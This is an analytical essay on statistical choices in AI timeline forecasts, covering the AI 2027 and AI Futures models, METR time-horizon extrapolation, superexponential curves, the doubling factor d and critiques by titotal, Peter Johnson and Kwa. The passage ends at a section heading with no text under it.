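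Lifland gave the 10% a distribution in his May 2025 update. He thanked Peter Johnson, another critic of the model, for suggesting or inspiring all the changes in that update. Adding the distribution moved the median about a month later, which is within the simulation's noise. titotal welcomed this change as a clear improvement. The input may still be important despite the small shift in the median, because some runs now have faster acceleration and others slower, and their effects on the median can largely cancel.

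Other inputs also had no distribution. For example, the April model set the share of AI progress that came from better algorithms at exactly half. Giving that share a distribution in May delayed Lifland's median by three months in the simpler model and two months in the other. The benchmarks-and-gaps model also assumed that growth in computing power would halve from 2029 if nobody had built a superhuman coder.

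A fixed input doesn't always make a forecast too narrow. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the required success rate at 80%, partly because they could express a stricter or looser requirement as a longer or shorter time horizon. The uncertainty about the time-horizon threshold then includes the uncertainty about reliability. This works only if the forecaster makes the threshold's interval wide enough for both.

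### The dispute over lognormal doubling times

The benchmarks-and-gaps model uses a second distribution of doubling times for progress after AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. Its 80% interval is 0.5 to 18 months, so the upper end is 36 times the lower end, compared with 3.6 times for the first distribution's interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The second distribution's median is lower, at 3 months instead of 4.7, but its mean is higher, at about 8 months instead of 5.4.

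Johnson argued that a lognormal was the wrong distribution for doubling times because it gave too much probability to extremely short ones. He preferred the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a growing quantity takes to reach a target when its growth is partly random. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon rises at an average rate *g*, with random shocks of variance *s*² per month. The time until the horizon first doubles then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with two parameters:

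μ = ln 2 ÷ *g*

λ = (ln 2)² ÷ *s*²

In the inverse Gaussian, μ is the mean doubling time, and λ gets smaller as the shocks get larger. Johnson tested the forecasters' distributions by matching each lognormal to an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance, then dividing μ by λ. He said this ratio should be far below 2 ÷ ln 2 (about 2.9) for a sensible growth process, and he also gave a stricter limit of 1 ÷ (2 × (ln 2)²) (about 1.04).

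Random shocks raise the average size of a growing quantity because lucky runs gain more than unlucky ones lose. This adds *s*²/2 to the average growth rate. The ratio reaches the looser limit of 2.9 when *s*²/2 equals *g*, so that half the average growth comes from the shocks. Johnson compared a process beyond this limit to a stock market model with so much noise that some companies' shares are bound to soar tomorrow.

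The ratio is e^(σ²) − 1, so it depends only on the interval's relative width. The table shows the results for both intervals.

| | 2.5 to 9 months | 0.5 to 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal median | 4.7 months | 3 months |
| Lognormal mean | 5.4 months | 8 months |
| Lognormal chance of a doubling time under one month | less than 0.1% | 22% |
| Matching inverse Gaussian, μ and λ | 5.37 and 18.9 | 7.97 and 1.32 |
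| Ratio of μ to λ | 0.28 | 6.1 |
| Inverse Gaussian median | 4.7 months | 2.1 months |
| Inverse Gaussian 80% interval | 2.5 to 9.1 months | 0.44 to 18.7 months |

Lifland had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plot a lognormal against an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and the two looked very similar. He had used an interval of 2.5 to 9 months, while Johnson's figures were for 0.5 to 18 months. After they cleared up this discrepancy, Johnson accepted that the narrower interval passed his test, but maintained that with the wider one, the uncertainty itself was producing the early dates.

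The simpler AI 2027 model uses only the narrower interval, so Johnson's test gives no reason to think that choosing a lognormal made that model's dates too early. The wider interval belongs to the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which Lifland trusted more.

Switching to an inverse Gaussian would not have solved the problem there. Johnson noted that the matching inverse Gaussian has nearly the same 80% interval as the lognormal. It also has a shorter median and a 29% chance of a doubling time under one month, compared with 22% for the lognormal. The lognormal gives more probability only to doubling times shorter than about 11 days. To make the early dates much rarer, the forecasters would also have had to narrow the distribution. An inverse Gaussian with a mean of 8 months and the same ratio as the narrower interval would have a median of about 7 months. Johnson expected a change of this kind to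 make the forecast much later, and he concluded that no good fix would leave the model intact.

The argument for the inverse Gaussian also depends on what the spread represents, as Johnson acknowledged. It applies when growth varies randomly from month to month. But the model draws one doubling time at the start of a run to represent the forecaster's uncertainty about the underlying pace, so the argument doesn't apply. The lognormal has an advantage here because if the doubling time is lognormal, so is the number of doublings per year, and the forecaster can think in terms of either.

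The width of the interval is a problem on either interpretation. In more than a fifth of runs, the first doubling time after RE-Bench is under a month, though the fastest trend the forecasters cited had a doubling time of 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic widened and lowered the interval partly because growth might be superexponential, which would make doublings shorter by then. But acceleration of 10% per doubling would only lower the interval to roughly 1.7 to 6.3 months. They also allowed for RE-Bench tasks differing from METR's and for AI possibly reaching the next milestone earlier than METR's trend implied.

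The first of these adjustments creates a further problem, because the model already chooses between superexponential, exponential and subexponential growth on each run. titotal pointed out that every run used the shorter doubling times, including runs on the exponential curve, where doubling times are supposed to stay the same. Lifland agreed that this was not ideal. He had been trying to balance the possible curves within a single estimate, and thought it made little difference because the time-horizon step played a fairly small part in that model. But with his inputs the step had a median of 18 months, longer than any of the other gaps, and an 80% interval of 2 to 144 months.

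Johnson found it odd to call the change in doubling times a speed-up when the mean had become longer. With a wide lognormal, growth can look slower or faster on average, depending on whether the forecaster averages doubling times or doublings per year. The mean doubling time rises from 5.4 to 8 months, but the mean number of doublings per year also rises, from about 3 to nearly 11, because the shortest doubling times dominate that average. Johnson said he would trust the model more if it kept a similar median with far fewer very fast runs, because too many runs implied that a superhuman coder already existed or was about to arrive.

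### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has no RE-Bench step, so the disputed interval is gone. Like the AI 2027 model, it extrapolates METR's time horizon against AI progress instead of calendar time, but it measures that progress in effective compute rather than 2024-months. It also calculates the research speed-up from other inputs. In the AI 2027 model, forecasters had to guess how much a superhuman coder would speed up research and then interpolate between today and that point.

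The new model works as a loop:

1. Human researchers, AI systems that write code and the computing power available for experiments together produce a certain amount of research.
2. That research makes training more efficient, though each further gain takes more research than the last.
3. Greater efficiency and more training computation raise effective compute.
4. Higher effective compute lengthens the time horizon and lets AI do more of the coding, which feeds back into the first step.

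The automated coder arrives when the time horizon reaches the required length. Forecasters can also require extra effective compute to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

The simulation continues past the automated coder to AI that does all the research. It therefore also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Taste matters more as coding becomes automated, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, however quickly its AI writes the code.

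Data support only some of the inputs. METR's measurements inform the estimates of the current time horizon and of how much effective compute each doubling of it takes. The forecasters based their estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. Records of past spending and hiring inform the estimates of growth in computing power and research staff, but the forecasters have to judge when that growth will slow.

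The time horizon an automated coder needs is largely a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. The doubling factor also rests mainly on judgement. It now has its own distribution, and Lifland's has a median of 0.92. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for an automated coder is late 2030, and its 90th percentile is 2062.

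As in the earlier model, the forecasters correlate some of the inputs. They correlate those that control how quickly AI improves at coding with those that control how quickly its research taste improves, so runs in which coding is automated early also tend to have rapid progress afterwards. Some inputs would link progress before and after coding is automated even without an imposed correlation, because they determine how much automation speeds up research in both periods.

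The forecasters measured this link by how quickly the research speed-up would keep doubling after full automation if only research taste improved. In 17% of all runs, each doubling would take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, an acceleration at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model's central case. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%.

Kokotajlo is not sure that early arrival of the automated coder should be correlated with rapid progress afterwards. If it arrives late, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then, and he suspects this could make later progress extremely fast. That would weaken the correlation or even reverse it. Such a change could alter which futures are likely under the model without changing any input's own interval.

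## Does the curve or its parameters move the predicted date more?

A forecast that mixes curves and also draws their parameters from distributions has two sources of spread. Runs on the same curve reach the milestone at different times because they draw different parameters, and the curves also have different average dates. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, separates the two:

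variance of the date = average variance within the curves + variance of the curves' average dates

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing the last term by the total gives the share of the variance that comes from not knowing which curve is right.

### Splitting the spread

A simplified version of the AI 2027 model illustrates how large that share can be. Suppose a forecaster assigns 50% probability to exponential growth and 50% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling time is lognormal with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which gives a mean of 5.4 months and a standard deviation of 2.9 months. Everything else is fixed, and AI does not speed up research.

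The wait on either curve is then the first doubling time multiplied by a constant. Ten doublings take 10 times as long as the first one on the exponential curve and 6.5 times as long on the superexponential curve. For 16.3 doublings, the multiples are 16.3 and 8.2. With two equally weighted curves, the variance between them is the square of half the gap between their mean waits. The figures in the table come from calculations on this simplified model, and the AI 2027 forecasters did not publish them.

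| | 10 doublings (Jurkovic's threshold) | 16.3 doublings (Lifland's threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait, superexponential | 35 months | 44 months |
| Mean wait, exponential | 54 months | 88 months |
| Standard deviation, superexponential | 19 months | 23 months |
| Standard deviation, exponential | 29 months | 47 months |
| Average variance within the curves | 584 | 1,364 |
| Variance between the curves | 88 | 473 |
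| Share between the curves | 13% | 26% |

The doubling time accounts for most of the spread at both thresholds. Its share is slightly inflated because the variance within the curves includes the interaction between the two inputs. A slow doubling time delays the predicted date by more months on the exponential curve. Attributing this interaction to the curve instead would raise the curve's share to 17% and 33% at the two thresholds.

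The curve's share of the variance grows with the distance to the threshold because the superexponential wait cannot exceed ten times the first doubling time, while the exponential wait keeps growing. Between Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's, the gap between the two mean waits grows from 19 months to 44, so the variance between the curves more than quintuples, while the variance within them slightly more than doubles. The curve's share approaches 64% as the threshold moves farther away, but it doesn't pass half until the threshold is more than a billion years of work, about 44 doublings away.

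The curve's share of the variance also depends on how well the forecaster knows the doubling time. If the interval were 4 to 5.6 months instead of 2.5 to 9, the curve would account for 71% of the variance at Jurkovic's threshold and 85% at Lifland's. Better measurements of the current pace would therefore reduce the total uncertainty but increase the curve's share of it. Uncertainty about other inputs lowers that share. Letting the threshold vary over Lifland's range, from one month to 1,200 years, reduces it from 26% to 21%.

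Much of the variance comes from a few very late runs, so the variance is a poor guide to whether the milestone could arrive soon. At Lifland's threshold, the chance of arrival within three years is 44% on the superexponential curve and 6% on the exponential one. About seven in eight of the runs that reach the milestone within three years use the superexponential curve.

### Switching the curve in the published models

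With Lifland's median inputs, the simpler AI 2027 model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one, a difference of 20 months. Changing the doubling time can move the date as much. By arithmetic from the published equations, shortening it from 4.5 months to 2.5 would make the exponential date about 17 months earlier, and lengthening it to 9 months would make the date about 38 months later.

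As in the simplified model, the curve strongly affects the chance of an early arrival. In their first reply to titotal, in 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that the updated AI 2027 models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027. Someone who accepted the rest of the modelling but was confident that growth was not superexponential would get a much lower figure, though still above 10%.

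Kokotajlo tried the same switch on the AI Futures Model in December 2025. With his inputs, the model predicted an automated coder in 2029. Switching to pure exponential growth moved the date to 2034. He then set the doubling time to about 4 months, the pace of recent years, and the exponential date moved back to 2030, cancelling four of the five years of delay.

The result is less balanced at a more distant threshold. The 2049 date in Kwa's complaint about the doubling factor *d* comes from setting *d* to 1, which makes growth exponential. Lifland's median threshold for an automated coder is about 125 years of work, or 19 doublings from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Together, those doublings take 19 times as much progress as the first one if *d* is 1, but 10 times as much if *d* is 0.92, Lifland's median. The extra progress would also have to come in the 2030s and 2040s, when computing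 power and research staff grow more slowly in the model. That probably explains much of the delay.

In the discussion that followed the model's release, one participant used the model's website to compare the effects of *d* and the doubling time. Raising *d* to 0.99 moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder to January 2040. Returning *d* to its starting value and raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. With those settings, a modest change in the shape of growth delays the date about as much as a doubling time that is hard to reconcile with the data. A *d* of 0.99 is nearly the exponential growth that METR assumed in its own extrapolation, whereas 9.5 months is well above METR's long-run estimate of about 7.

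Kokotajlo was unsure whether he should have held his other inputs fixed when he switched curves. On what he considers the natural reading, an AI has a time horizon of one month if a company would do better to use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than a month and hire a human for much longer ones. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length then has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. A forecaster who prefers exponential growth but expects such an AI eventually therefore needs another interpretation of time horizons, and perhaps another threshold. Changing the threshold could remove some of the five-year delay.

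Other parts of a model can matter more than either the curve or the doubling time. With superexponential growth and Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the AI 2027 model and in December 2031 in the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project attributed about one year of that difference to revised parameters, mostly those that govern the time horizon, and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. It attributed about two years to a smaller research speed-up before the milestone, and the rest to including the computing power that experiments need. Both models used a superexponential curve, so the choice of curve, which the AI 2027 mixture was built to represent, explains little of the difference.

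By August 2026 the group had become less willing to base its dates on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes two serious weaknesses of the method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". The group was turning to other measures, including how much AI speeds up work and AI revenue.

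### The nanosecond test and the shifted curve

The AI 2027 forecast still peaked in 2026 when tested with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Lifland first responded by giving less weight to superexponential growth. In December 2025, he added in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon on a superexponential curve should also lengthen the first doubling time.

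His example starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 5 months, then lowers the horizon to one millisecond. He recommends shifting the curve to the right, so that it still has a doubling time of 5 months when it reaches 15 minutes. Getting from a millisecond to 15 minutes takes almost 20 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the first has to take about 40 months. The curve then needs 29 years to reach 15 minutes, and its singularity comes after more than 33 years instead of 50 months.

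The same treatment removes the peak in the nanosecond test. With a doubling time of 4.5 months at 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the singularity would be about 163 years away.

Lifland shifts the curve because he thinks the difficulty of the next doubling should depend on what AI can already do, not on the date. On the curve in his example, the doubling time would fall to about 19 days by the time AI reached a horizon of 100 working years. A forecaster who then reset the horizon to 15 minutes but kept the 19-day doubling time would be ignoring the slower doublings that had already happened.

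This is a good answer to the nanosecond test. The test changed the horizon but held fixed another input that should change with it on a superexponential curve. The published code didn't link the two, so changing the horizon alone gave absurd results. But the April forecast always started from a horizon of 15 minutes, so the missing link didn't affect its published dates.

The reply is less convincing when measurement error makes the starting horizon uncertain, because the superexponential forecast is insensitive to that kind of error. Suppose METR discovered that all its tasks took people a third as long as it had thought. Every horizon on its graph would fall by two-thirds, but the measured doubling time would stay the same, so forecasters would have no reason to lengthen it. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and Lifland's threshold, this correction would delay the milestone by 7 months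 on the exponential curve and by little more than one month on the superexponential curve.

Shifting the curve also leaves the threshold with almost no effect on the superexponential date. Lifland can accept this because he expects the time horizon to become infinite eventually, so the small effect follows from his view rather than from a fault in the program.

### Johnson's two terms

Peter Johnson changed the AI 2027 model's inputs, reran it, and found that the length of task that current AI could do barely affected the results. He attributed this mainly to the model's superexponential curve and research speed-up. The curve had 40% to 45% of the weight and a singularity between 25 and 90 months away, which the speed-up then brought closer. Johnson thought this practically guaranteed a median two to five years away. In his view, the curve and the speed-up completely determined the headline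 result, while AI's current abilities, the abilities required and the supply of computing power contributed little.

With Lifland's central values, the superexponential curve alone cuts the calculated wait from 73 months to 37, the research speed-up alone cuts it to 38, and the two together cut it to 19. The speed-up roughly halves the wait on every curve, however long the wait, because its strength in the published code depends on what fraction of the progress to the milestone AI has already made. Correcting the error in that code would shrink the reduction from 48% to about 35%.

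Johnson's claim that nothing else matters goes too far, though. The wait on every curve is proportional to the first doubling time, and his range of 25 to 90 months is the forecasters' interval for that doubling time multiplied by ten. In the simplified two-curve model, the doubling time accounts for more of the variance than the curve does. His criticism applies much better to the starting horizon and the threshold. These have little effect on the superexponential curve, but they can still move the exponential runs by years.

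Lifland made a similar point at first. The medians in Johnson's results ranged from 2027 to 2035, and those seemed to him very different forecasts. He thought it was reasonable for the early percentiles to be similar, because growth might be superexponential. He later conceded that the simulation behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low, and said he had implemented the superexponential curve crudely.

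Lifland defended keeping both terms, arguing that AI helping with research and longer tasks becoming easier to master are different processes. He agreed that the forecast should have given more prominence to the possibility of superexponential growth. Johnson wanted such assumptions at the front of the forecast, along with tests of how much the result depended on them. Lifland guessed that a more rigorous model would have led to similar conclusions about whether a superhuman coder by 2027 was plausible. Johnson doubted this, at least if the extra work included tests of the two terms.

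The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems titotal and Johnson had raised, along with a few smaller ones, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. That is a larger change than switching its curve from superexponential to exponential produced. The corrections weakened both of Johnson's terms by reducing the early research speed-up and making the chance of superexponential growth depend on the time horizon. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, still high enough for Lifland to call that date plausible.

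## Should the shape of growth be a choice between curves or one more parameter?

The AI 2027 model picked one of three named growth curves on each run. The AI Futures Model uses a single growth formula and draws the doubling factor *d* from a distribution. The two methods are closely related, since a mixture of curves with *d* at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 is a distribution for *d* with all its probability on three values. But they require different judgements from the forecaster and rule out different futures.

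### The case for separate curves

A forecaster may have different reasons for believing in different curves. The argument for METR's straight line is that it fits the data with few parameters. The case for superexponential growth rests mostly on ideas about what long tasks require, and the case for a slowdown rests mostly on the history of other technologies, whose growth often levels off. A forecaster can judge each argument separately and weight each curve accordingly. None of these arguments helps much in deciding whether *d* should be 0.92 or 0.95.

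Readers who disagree with the weights can change them without running the model. In the earlier example, weights of 45%, 45% and 10% gave about a 45% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028. A reader who rejects superexponential growth can drop the first curve and rescale the other two weights to 82% and 18%, which lowers the chance to about 17%. Making the same correction to a forecast that samples *d* requires choosing a new distribution and rerunning the model. The AI Futures Project's website lets readers do this, but many will only see the published dates.

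Separate curves also make it easy to see which assumption produces the early dates. When a forecaster samples *d*, the strongly accelerating runs and the nearly exponential ones end up in one smooth distribution, and readers can't tell them apart unless the forecaster also reports the dates for different ranges of *d*.

Another advantage of separate curves is that each can have its own values for the other inputs. A forecaster who shares Kokotajlo's doubt about keeping the same threshold under exponential growth can give the exponential curve a different one. With a sampled *d*, the forecaster would have to specify a correlation between *d* and the threshold, which is harder to estimate and explain. The AI 2027 forecasters used the same threshold distribution for all three of their curves.

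### What a list of three curves leaves out

Infinitely many curves are superexponential, as titotal points out. The AI 2027 model gave 40% to 45% of its weight to one of them, in which each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. That curve takes 37 months with Lifland's central inputs, before any research speed-up. It would take 51 months if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, and 22 months if each were 20% shorter. A forecaster could accept every argument for superexponential growth and still have no reason to prefer 37 months to 51 or 22.

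The best-known graph on the AI 2027 website showed a different curve from the same family. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but titotal noticed that the model used 10%. The forecasters later explained that the curve was simplified and that the larger percentage could be seen as a crude allowance for AI's help with research.

The mixture assigns no probability to shapes between the listed curves. This affects the forecast dates less than it affects how a forecaster can use new measurements, because the first doubling time varies between runs and fills in the gap between the curves' central dates. If METR's next few doublings each took 5% less time than the one before, a forecaster using the mixture would have to treat this as a noisy version of either a 0% or a 10% reduction. A forecaster who samples *d* could move its distribution towards 0.95.

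The AI 2027 mixture also gives no probability to other kinds of curve, such as one that levels off. Even its subexponential curve eventually passes every threshold. In one of the futures that titotal drew for comparison, the time horizon follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 10 hours, so the superhuman coder never arrives. He chose the 10 hours arbitrarily and didn't endorse the curve. A forecaster can add a plateau to a mixture by giving it a weight, and can then debate that weight with critics.

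### Sampling the doubling factor

In the AI Futures Model, *d* applies to the effective compute that each doubling of the time horizon requires. The table shows how much progress 20 doublings require, as a multiple of what the first doubling requires. Lifland's median threshold for an automated coder is about 20 doublings away.

| *d* | 20 doublings | The twentieth doubling alone | Infinitely many doublings |
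|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 33.1 | 2.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 0.38 | 20 |
| 0.92 | 10.1 | 0.21 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.14 | 10 |

A mixture with half its weight on *d* = 0.9 and half on *d* = 1 allows only two totals, 8.8 and 20. If *d* is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1, the total has a 50% chance of falling between 10.5 and 15.9, a range to which the mixture assigns no probability.

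Equal increases in *d* have larger and larger effects. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 4 units, from 0.95 to 1 adds 7, and from 1 to 1.05 adds 13. A forecaster whose uncertainty about *d* is symmetric will therefore get a distribution of dates with a long late tail. The choice of distribution for the shape still matters when the shape is treated as an ordinary parameter.

Lifland chose his median of 0.92 partly because a value such as 0.7 seemed too aggressive compared with other trends and matched the past poorly. He also tried to check his intuition by estimating how hard the next doubling would be at various time horizons before working out which values of *d* his answers corresponded to. He considered this weak evidence, though substantial compared with the little else he had. The exercise was an attempt to justify the strength of the acceleration, which the April 2025 forecast never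 explained.

The model also allows values of *d* above 1, so slowing growth doesn't need a separate curve. Any continuous distribution over *d* gives exactly exponential growth zero probability, because *d* = 1 is a single point, but values very close to 1 give almost the same forecast.

The probability near *d* = 1, where growth is exponential, matters most. A bell curve for *d* centred on 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.05, puts less than 5% of the probability between 0.99 and 1.01, whereas the AI 2027 forecasters gave exponential growth 45% and 50%. Replacing their three curves with this bell curve would nearly rule out exponential growth without any argument against it. A forecaster who thinks the trend may really be exponential can avoid this by, for example, giving 40% to *d* = 1 exactly and spreading the other 60% over a range. The forecast is then a mixture again, with *d* as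 a parameter in one of its parts.

### One formula for every run

Any *d* below 1 leads to a finite-time singularity, or more precisely to an infinite time horizon at a finite level of effective compute. With a median of 0.92, at least half of Lifland's draws are below 1, compared with his 45% weight in the AI 2027 model. When *d* is close to 1, the singularity is too distant to matter much. At *d* = 0.99, for example, reaching it takes 100 times as much progress as the first doubling.

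The more important restriction is that every draw follows the same formula. To show how much depends on it, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. The first was the AI 2027 formula without the research speed-up. The best fit had a first doubling of 4.6 months and made each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The second, which he called "quadexp", also had three parameters, and its number of doublings after *t* years works out as

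2.17*t* + 0.1*t*²

Progress on this curve starts at 2.17 doublings a year, and that rate rises by 0.2 every year. Growth is superexponential, but the time horizon is finite on every date. This curve and the first one fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first had reached an infinite time horizon and this one a horizon of a few months.

No single value of *d* describes the second curve, because its acceleration fades: the ratio between successive doubling times rises from about 0.96 at the start to 0.98 by the tenth doubling. Widening the distribution for *d* would never produce this curve, so a forecaster would have to add the second formula and give it a weight. Sampling *d* captures uncertainty about how strong the acceleration is well, but it doesn't capture uncertainty about whether the acceleration fades, stops or starts late.

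### Curves that change course

In his May 2025 revision of the AI 2027 model, Lifland let superexponential growth start partway through a run, and made it more likely as the time horizon lengthened. According to titotal's account of the revised code, 25% of runs were superexponential from the start, 10% were subexponential, and the rest were exponential until they reached one of several time horizons, when they became superexponential. About 90% of runs would therefore become superexponential if they went on for long enough.

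One of the later starting points, with a probability of roughly 15%, was a horizon of about one working day, nearly five doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. If those doublings take 4.5 months each and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, Lifland's original threshold is 54 months away. That is almost midway between the superexponential curve's 37 months and the exponential curve's 73, in the region the original list left empty.

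titotal couldn't see why growth should follow such a path. The recent speed-up in METR's data cannot support it, because growth is still exponential at that point in the revised model. AI's help with research is a separate part of the model, so that cannot explain it either. The only argument left was that going from tasks of a week to tasks of a year might be easier than going from an hour to a week, and he didn't think this justified the delay.

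He was right about the first two arguments, but the third fits a delayed start better than an immediate one. If acceleration comes from skills that matter mainly in long projects, it should appear once AI can attempt long projects. Lifland later guessed that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. The revised model lacked a reason for its particular starting points and probabilities, or for an abrupt change at any of those points.

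The AI Futures Model went back to a constant *d* that applies from the first doubling. Lifland made this choice even though his own estimates of difficulty at different horizons had suggested that the formula accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other functions but found none of similar simplicity that matched his estimates better, and he said he was very open to changing the formula.

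Kokotajlo raised another possibility in December 2025, when he listed his doubts about extrapolating METR's trend. He asked whether forecasters should give new paradigms a certain chance each year of changing the slope. To see how such a model would behave, suppose the time horizon doubles every 6 months and the milestone is ten doublings away. At the end of each year there is a 20% chance that a new training method halves the doubling time, and this can happen only once.

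| When the slope changes | Probability | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 20% | 3 years |
| After 2 years | 16% | 3.5 years |
| After 3 years | 13% | 4 years |
| After 4 years | 10% | 4.5 years |
| Not before the milestone | 41% | 5 years |

The median wait is 4.5 years. Every path consists of straight lines on a logarithmic graph, so none reaches infinity in a finite time, and the forecaster can include slowdowns as easily as speed-ups. Kokotajlo, for example, thought the faster growth since 2024 might have come from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and that they could not keep scaling it up at that rate. The slope would then fall back towards its old value.

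This kind of model requires estimates of the frequency, size and direction of future changes in slope. These are hard to estimate because METR's record since 2019 contains perhaps one such change. Choosing a distribution for *d* requires less information.

A forecast by Peter Wildeford, also built on METR's data, is simpler because it leaves out the causes of progress. It allows for doublings that get easier or harder, but it doesn't separately model AI's contribution to research or changes in the growth of computing power and staff. Any acceleration or slowdown in the forecast therefore has to combine all of these effects. If AI begins to speed up research while chips become scarce, the two may partly cancel, and the forecaster has to guess the net effect. The advantage is that METR can directly measure whether doublings are taking less time. But the forecast can't be used to estimate what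 would happen if investment slowed. In the AI Futures Model, *d* covers only the relationship between effective compute and the time horizon, and other inputs cover the rest.

### The dispute over complexity

More flexible curves need more parameters, and titotal thinks the AI 2027 models already had too many. His formula for a simplified version of the superexponential curve, with the research speed-up included, had six parameters. He counted nine for the complete time-horizon model and about five more for benchmarks-and-gaps. METR's graph had 11 data points. His two fitted curves had already shown that three parameters were enough to give wildly different forecasts from the same data. He saw a severe danger that, with so many more, forecasters would smuggle in the answer they wanted or overfit, matching the noise in a small data set instead of the trend behind it.

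He anticipated the defence that all these factors affect AI progress. He replied that the supply of training data, regulation, economic growth and the number of talented people at AI companies also affect it, yet the model includes none of them. A forecaster who wants to include every relevant factor must also know how they interact, which would take far better evidence than anyone has.

The AI 2027 forecasters agreed that a simpler model is better, all else being equal. But if they left out a factor they thought important, they would want to adjust the result by intuition afterwards. They considered it more transparent to include the factor in the model with an explicit number that others could see and dispute.

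The forecasters chose most of their parameter values by judgement, including the 10% and the 0.92, so the 11 data points have too little influence on these inputs to correct a bad guess. This is closer to the reverse of overfitting in the strict sense, which happens when a computer chooses parameter values to match the data. titotal's other worry still applies, that a forecaster may settle on inputs because the answer looks right. Publishing the inputs helps readers notice this but doesn't prevent it.

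The forecasters' reply is strongest for factors with a predictable direction. Leaving out a slowdown in computing power, for example, is the same as assuming it won't happen. The reply is weaker for *d*, because people who disagree about *d* also disagree about what a long time horizon means. Writing down 0.92 shows readers the judgement but gives them little to check it against.

### Forecasting without a time horizon

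Kwa concluded that the time horizon was the wrong quantity to forecast from. He counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine *d*. His eight-parameter alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), starts from uplift, the amount by which AI already speeds up people's work, and uses neither the time horizon nor *d*.

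The model has a loop like the one in the AI Futures Model, except that effective compute *E* directly sets the fraction *f* of research tasks that AI can do:

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln *E* − ln *E*₅₀))

*E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Getting from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/*v*). Kwa put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so the multiple is between 4.5 and 67.

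These ranges already largely determine the date. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. He assumed software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that pace held, reaching 99% automation would take 3 years at the fast end of the range for *v* and a little over 8 at the slow end. The full model also accounts for AI's growing help with research, the rising difficulty of further gains, and slower growth in staff and computing power after 2029.

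Kwa excluded superexponential growth in the time horizon to be cautious. He also assumed that automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it. But his model still depends on a choice of shape, the S-shaped curve for *f*. He chose that curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1, and because it seemed natural to him that, past the halfway point, each unit of progress should automate a constant share of the remaining work. If the last tasks turn out to be much harder than the first, the curve is wrong, and no value of *v* in his range will correct it.

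One of the AI Futures Model's developers welcomed the approach but found the result "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than his model's output, and said he might need other simple models for cases in which progress takes longer. In his model, dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty.

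The way he specified his inputs helps explain the narrow result. Each has a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends of its range. Unlike a lognormal, it gives no probability to extreme values beyond those limits. The inputs are also independent, so several slow values seldom occur together. The projections for staff and computing power are the same on every run. A model with eight parameters is easier to understand than one with 33, but it also has fewer ways for a run to come out late.

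In the discussion that followed, Kwa argued that rough figures for uplift were already evidence against very late dates. He took an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, equivalent to 37.5% automation, and assumed that automation had been at most 20% a year earlier. On the S-curve, that is a one-year rise of 0.88 in the logarithm of *f* ÷ (1 − *f*). If that pace held, AI would do 95% of the research by the time its horizon reached 14 years, well below the 125 years in Lifland's median inputs. Kwa thought this should put the date before about 2045, even with *d* at 1. The developer replied that the 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8. This correction strengthens Kwa's argument, since it raises the yearly change to about 1.16.

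The developer's main objection was that there was very little evidence about uplift or the curve it follows, and he doubted that measuring it would narrow forecasts much. Kwa accepted that better data were necessary. He thought the remaining uncertainty was whether later automation would be as easy as the early automation people were already seeing, which is a question about the shape of the curve.

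### How the 2026 updates treat shape

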